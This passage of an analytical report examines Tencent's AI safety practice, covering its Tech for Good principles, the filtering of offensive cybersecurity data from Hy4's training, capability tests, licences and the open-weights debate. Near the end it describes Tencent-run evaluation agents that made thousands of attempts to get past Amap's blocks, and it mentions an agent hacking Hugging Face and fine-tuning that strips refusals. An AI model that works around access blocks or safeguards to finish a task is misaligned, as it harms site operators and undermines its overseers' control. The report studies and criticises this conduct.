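|---|---|---|
| Serve humanity | Uphold core socialist values | A broader purpose, without a test |
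| Manage risks | Prevent discrimination; protect privacy; act against users who break the law | A general promise to prevent misuse |
| Set red lines and respond to risks | Assess public services; stop and correct illegal output | Coverage of development, before any public service exists |
| Tell users about limits | Label AI-generated content | Explanations of what the AI can't do |
| Work with industry | No comparable duty | Voluntary cooperation |

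As written, the second and third principles go furthest beyond the law. Tencent's promise to manage risks also covers AI still in development, which the Interim Measures exempt. The term "misuse" is broad enough to include cyberattacks and weapons, for which the official tests set no pass mark. The strength of these promises depends on the red lines, which the principles do not include.

The mission has not produced a public target for AI safety, and the chapter on AI gives no refusal rate or count of incidents. Tencent does set measurable goals in other areas. It promises to cut emissions from its own operations and purchased energy by 70% between 2021 and 2030, and it reports its progress every year. It also requires staff to fix critical cybersecurity vulnerabilities within two hours. It could set measurable safety goals for Hunyuan too.

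The joint review before launch is the closest thing to a veto. Tencent says the review is meant to assess safety and compliance and make sure the model meets regulatory requirements. Reviewers may well be able to block a model that fails. Tencent doesn't say whether they could block one that is legal but, in their view, bad for society, or whether they have ever done so.

#### The case for Tencent

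The best argument for Tencent is that a mission can influence decisions without working like a regulation. An employee who wants to delay a risky feature can cite a mission that senior management has publicly endorsed, and investors can hold the company to it. Federated Hermes recommended in 2019 that Tencent adopt principles for the ethical use of AI, and credits the company with describing its approach in successive annual reports.

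The mission may also affect what Tencent builds. Tencent says that when WeChat's payment service detects a possible scam, an assistant that runs on Hunyuan can message or call the user to talk them out of the transfer. In 2026, Tencent also limited the hacking knowledge in Hy4, although the official tests had no pass mark for that risk. This is better evidence of going beyond compliance than anything in the principles, though Tencent also had commercial and reputational reasons to do it.

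#### The case against

Critics have focused on the power that Tencent and the Chinese state have over users. In May 2023, the investor Federated Hermes raised with Tencent a report in which the ratings firm Sustainalytics alleged that the company had breached a United Nations principle on human rights through its content moderation and by sharing user data with the Chinese government. Federated Hermes also raised Tencent's low score from Ranking Digital Rights, which compares how technology companies treat users. As of December 2023, Tencent did not regularly report how many data requests it received from governments and other third parties.

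Tencent replied that it holds itself to the highest standards of data security and privacy and tries to follow the law wherever it operates. Its published policy is to check whether government demands are valid before complying. Sustainalytics later improved Tencent's overall ESG rating from medium to low risk, citing better privacy management. Tencent fact-checked the case study, so harsher criticism probably exists elsewhere. The case study also concerns WeChat and the company as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about Hunyuan.

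It does point to Tech for Good's main weakness as a safety principle, which is that "good" has no definition independent of the law. Suppose a student asks Yuanbao about a political event that Chinese rules restrict. "Value for Users" would seem to favour a full and accurate answer, while the Interim Measures may forbid one. Tencent also endorses the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek and receive information. But the covenant binds states, and a regulator can suspend Yuanbao, so Tencent has to follow the regulator here, whatever its mission favours.

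Tencent's Tech for Good mission could add more where the law sets no requirements, as is largely the case for dangerous capabilities. Tencent could publish its red lines, report how its models perform against them and say who can stop a release. As of its 2025 report, its principles included none of these measures and mostly restated legal compliance as a corporate purpose.

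## How has Tencent handled dangerous capabilities and straying agents?

Tencent tried to make its open model Hy4 less useful to hackers by limiting what the model learned. Less than three weeks before Hy4's launch on 4 November 2026, Tencent admitted that agents it was running to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. These problems need different remedies, because taking hacking material out of a model's training does little to stop an agent that keeps looking for a way around a block.

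### What Tencent left out of Hy4's training

Tencent kept cybersecurity data on writing proofs of concept and repairing vulnerabilities but removed data on exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the company's launch-day blog post. Reverse engineering means working out how a program functions without its source code, and penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

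A *proof of concept* is code or an input that shows a flaw is real, for instance by making a program crash. An *exploit* uses the flaw to do something the attacker wants, such as taking over the machine. Defenders need proofs of concept to confirm bug reports and check that patches work, so Tencent had a good reason to keep them. But attackers also have to trigger a flaw before they can exploit it, so Hy4 probably learned part of their work from data that Tencent classes as defensive. The filter also hurts defenders, because analysts reverse-engineer malware to find out what it does.

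According to 智东西, Tencent claimed only that it had tried to avoid improving any of Hy4's offensive abilities. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) overstated this when it reported that Tencent had "stripped out" the model's hacking capabilities. The narrower claim is more believable, because a model can gain a good deal of hacking ability from ordinary programming, and Tencent trained Hy4 to write, run and debug software.

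The filter's effect also depends on when in training Tencent applied it. Most public hacking tutorials would appear in pre-training, when a model is trained on a huge amount of general text. If Tencent filtered only the specialised security examples it added later, Hy4 could still have been trained on those tutorials. The launch-day accounts place the filtering "during training", which could mean either stage.

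Moonshot AI, a Chinese rival, had limited its newest model's offensive abilities a month before Tencent did, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). The article links the Hy4 launch to a series of AI-driven cyberattacks around the world.

### What the tests found

Tencent's security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign of a heightened risk that people could use it to hack software or get around defences, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Reuters report. The finding is hard to interpret without a baseline. It could mean that Hy4 is no riskier than other open models, its own preview version or a search engine, which would be very different results.

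Tencent gave more detail on biology, where internal experts audited records of Hy4's work and judged that it knew the basics well but had limited ability to turn them into a workable experimental plan. According to 智东西, Tencent said that Hy4 was clearly behind frontier models at designing open-ended experiments, and that the company had found no evidence that Hy4 would make biological or chemical harm much easier. BigGo Finance reports Tencent's conclusion as "well below high-risk thresholds".

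An audit like this can find dangerous answers, but its results depend on how hard the testers tried to get them. A stronger test would give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, then compare how well each group planned a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Being behind frontier models is also weak reassurance, since those models could themselves be dangerous.

Tencent's argument about biological risk therefore rests on Hy4's lack of ability. The filtering it described covers cybersecurity data. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) presents the limits on that data as also reducing misuse in harmful biological research, but removing penetration-testing manuals would do very little to prevent such misuse.

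In the same blog post, Tencent said Hy4 helped build HyCell, a small model for analysing single cells that matched a leading model about 14 times its size. This suggests that Hy4 is useful in some areas of biology. It doesn't contradict the audit, because computational work is different from planning laboratory experiments.

Tencent published the promised system card with the weights on 20 November. 凤凰网 reported that the card covers the company's evaluation methods, results and known risks. Neither that report nor TechNode's gives the thresholds or Hy4's scores, or mentions outside testers.

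Tencent released the card and the weights together, so outsiders could not use the card to object before the release became irreversible. The 16 days between launch and the release of the weights did give Tencent some protection, because Hy4 ran only on hosted services and Tencent could look for misuse and still withdraw the model. The smaller Hy4 flash had only two such days, according to the dates in 凤凰网's *腾讯Hy4 flash正式开源* (2026).

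The safeguards in Tencent's launch release focus on cybersecurity and biology. Tencent also claims progress towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to develop better AI. Hy4 and a research agent called Hyra 2.0 made the training of a smaller model with the same architecture 20.1% faster. This is a modest engineering gain, far from a runaway process. Still, Tencent presents the ability as a selling point, while China's 2024 testing document instructed companies to watch for AI that modifies itself.

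### Why filtering may outlast refusal training

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests usually still contains the information needed to answer them. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. If the information was never in the training data, this kind of fine-tuning reveals little, and the attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes suitable data, computing power and some skill.

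O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they used a keyword list and a classifier to remove text related to biological threats from the training data. The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 training steps. The models resisted substantially, outperforming existing post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that the researchers supplied in the prompt.

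That weakness matters a lot for Hy4. Tencent built the model to search the web and use tools, and it can take in about a million tokens at once, enough for several books. Even if Hy4 never learned a hacking technique, a user could give it a manual that explains it. Filtering would hinder an expert less than a beginner who doesn't know what to look up.

The study is also only indirect evidence about hacking. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific facts and procedures, which a filter can find. Hacking depends more on general skill with code, and Tencent can't remove that skill without ruining Hy4 as a programming assistant. Hy4 also has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models in the study, and larger models may relearn a missing subject from fewer examples.

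If Tencent did filter the pre-training text, the filtering would benefit even the published base model, which may rarely refuse requests to begin with. Tencent could measure this benefit by fine-tuning Hy4 on offensive material itself and reporting how much ability came back and how much the fine-tuning cost. Outsiders would learn more about the safeguard from that test than from a finding that the unmodified model seems safe.

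### Did Tencent filter the August preview?

Tencent had already published the weights of a preview of Hy4 in August. The preview's model card says that Tencent's security experts helped build the training data. It mentions no filtering of offensive material and reports no safety tests, although Tencent described the November system card as a continuation of its usual practice.

Outsiders could look for signs of filtering by testing how well the preview and the final model develop exploits. A clear drop in the final model would suggest that the filter had worked. Writing proofs of concept would be a poor test, because it is one of the two skills that Tencent deliberately kept in Hy4.

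The filter may not have covered all the data that shaped the final model. The preview and final versions have the same number of parameters, and 智东西 reports that Tencent expanded both pre-training and later training for the final one. If Tencent continued from the preview's weights instead of starting again, leaving offensive material out of the new data would not have erased what the model had already learned.

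Tencent can't recall the preview from people who have already downloaded it. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, showed 2,123 downloads in a month, and Tencent also offered the files on three other sites. If the preview is unfiltered, someone who wants to avoid Hy4's restrictions can use it instead and lose only the improvements made since August.

### What the licences let Tencent control

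Tencent used to attach more conditions to its open models. It released Hunyuan-Large under its own community licence, which did not cover the European Union. Later versions of that licence also excluded the United Kingdom and South Korea. The terms include an acceptable use policy that forbids using the model to harm others or circumventing its safeguards.

The licence also covers other developers' models if they were trained on synthetic data that Hunyuan generated. Tencent counts these models as derivatives of Hunyuan, though it does not count the generated text itself as one. A company that used Hunyuan's answers to train a competing model could therefore be in breach.

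These terms give Tencent grounds to withdraw permission or sue, if it can identify who broke them. That may deter a company with a registered office, but not a criminal. The territorial exclusions probably have more to do with Tencent's legal exposure than with safety, because a hacker in Paris can download the same files as one in Singapore.

Tencent released both the Hy4 preview and the final Hy4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone in any country can use, modify and sell the model, as long as they keep the required notices. Tencent can't revoke this permission, and the licence doesn't restrict how people use the model. Tencent can therefore no longer use the licence to stop someone from retraining Hy4 for hacking, although criminal law still applies.

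The licence change probably makes little difference to determined attackers, who would have ignored the old terms. It helps legitimate security researchers, who can now retrain the model to attack their own systems without breaking the licence. It also removes Tencent's leverage over businesses that care about contracts, including any that host Hy4 for customers without filtering their requests.

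TechNode reported that Tencent kept its own licence for the smaller Hy4 flash. The more capable model has a looser licence, which suggests that Tencent does not base its terms on how dangerous a model could be.

### Yao Shunyu on biology and open models

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, warned in November 2026 that AI would soon reach a critical threshold in biology. According to BigGo Finance, he expects this to speed up drug discovery but also raise the risk of bioweapons and new pandemics. The Decoder reported the same month that he does not think closing off models is the solution.

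His position is easier to defend for Hy4 than for later models. Tencent admits that Hy4 is well behind the best closed models, and other Chinese companies publish open models of similar strength. Withholding Hy4 would prevent little harm because attackers could use those open models instead, and it would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful model.

Closed models have also caused serious incidents. In July, an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, even though OpenAI kept the model on its own servers. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, cites that attack to argue that closed models are not inherently safer. Defenders also need capable models, and with an open one they don't depend on another company's rules about what the model will answer.

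Someone who opposes open release can accept all this and still object that mistakes are harder to correct. A developer can cut off access to a closed model that turns out to help people design pathogens, but with open weights, as Webster points out, anyone with enough computing power can use the model however they like, including for attacks. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, likewise sees the growing popularity of these models as exposing the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. The argument is especially strong in biology because a single release of a contagious pathogen could harm people worldwide.

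Yao's own forecast strengthens that objection. If the threshold is close, being behind the frontier will keep Tencent's models below it for only a short time. Tencent's statement that Hy4 is below "high-risk thresholds" implies that the company has such thresholds, but the launch-day accounts do not define them or describe what Tencent would do if a model crossed one. Tencent could answer much of the objection without giving up open models by publishing a limit, releasing the weights of models below it and offering the rest only as a hosted service.

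The government may end up making this decision. In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported that policy analysts had warned that tighter rules could be imminent as Chinese open models catch up with the frontier. In a speech that July, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. Webster notes that Xi also called for keeping AI secure and controllable, so the speech did not commit Beijing to allowing open release however great the risk.

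### The agents that kept trying

Outside researchers were the first to disclose that Tencent's agents had strayed. On 14 October 2026, the AI safety group Swarmchasers reported that "rogue" agents had repeatedly tried to get information from Amap, Alibaba's equivalent of Google Maps. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the group recorded 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October from infrastructure it linked to Tencent Cloud. By "rogue" it meant agents acting outside their intended scope or completing a task in an unintended way.

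The agents were looking for harmless information, such as which entrances people commonly used at Chinese parks, museums and zoos. When Amap blocked their routine requests, they kept trying other ways to get it. Most attempts failed or returned nothing useful, but a few produced data, including visitor arrivals at Chengdu Zoo. Swarmchasers could not determine whether any agent had read the data or finished its task, and found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main defences against bots.

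On 16 October, Tencent acknowledged the unintended browsing. Its Hunyuan unit said that the activity did not come from its own models and that a review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. Tencent promised stricter controls on network access and closer monitoring of agents. Reuters said this appeared to be the first time a major Chinese company had acknowledged rogue behaviour by agents, and described the case as less serious than the incidents American companies had disclosed.

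Tencent was still responsible for the behaviour even though, as it pointed out, its own models didn't produce it. Tencent was running the evaluation and had to set the limits on what the agents could reach. The absence of deliberate targeting is only partly reassuring, because an agent that tries to get around every block to complete its task can cause this kind of trouble without anyone aiming it at Amap.

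The attempts began 13 days after Zhu Dianjun, the Tencent vice president, described the company's sandbox and other defences for agents. Either Tencent had not applied those defences to its evaluation agents or the settings were too loose. The remedies Tencent promised cover the same areas as those defences. The recorded attempts stopped six days before Swarmchasers published, so Tencent may already have noticed the problem, but it said nothing publicly until after publication.

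Filtering hacking data would probably not have prevented any of this, because the trouble came from how the agents responded to a refusal. Hy4 can now operate a computer itself, so Tencent has to deal with the same tendency in its own model.

In one small example, a reviewer at 智东西 asked Hy4 to build a presentation from SpaceX's financial results. One file downloaded very slowly, so Hy4 fetched the same text from the US securities regulator's website. A regional block stopped it from getting another file, so it searched for the information elsewhere and told the user about the restriction. The reviewer found that Hy4 hardly ever acted without permission.

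This was helpful behaviour, and Hy4 was open about what it had done. It also shows why rules for agents are hard to write, because users often want an agent to look for another source. A rule would have to distinguish a slow download from a site that has refused access, and specify which of these a regional block counts as.
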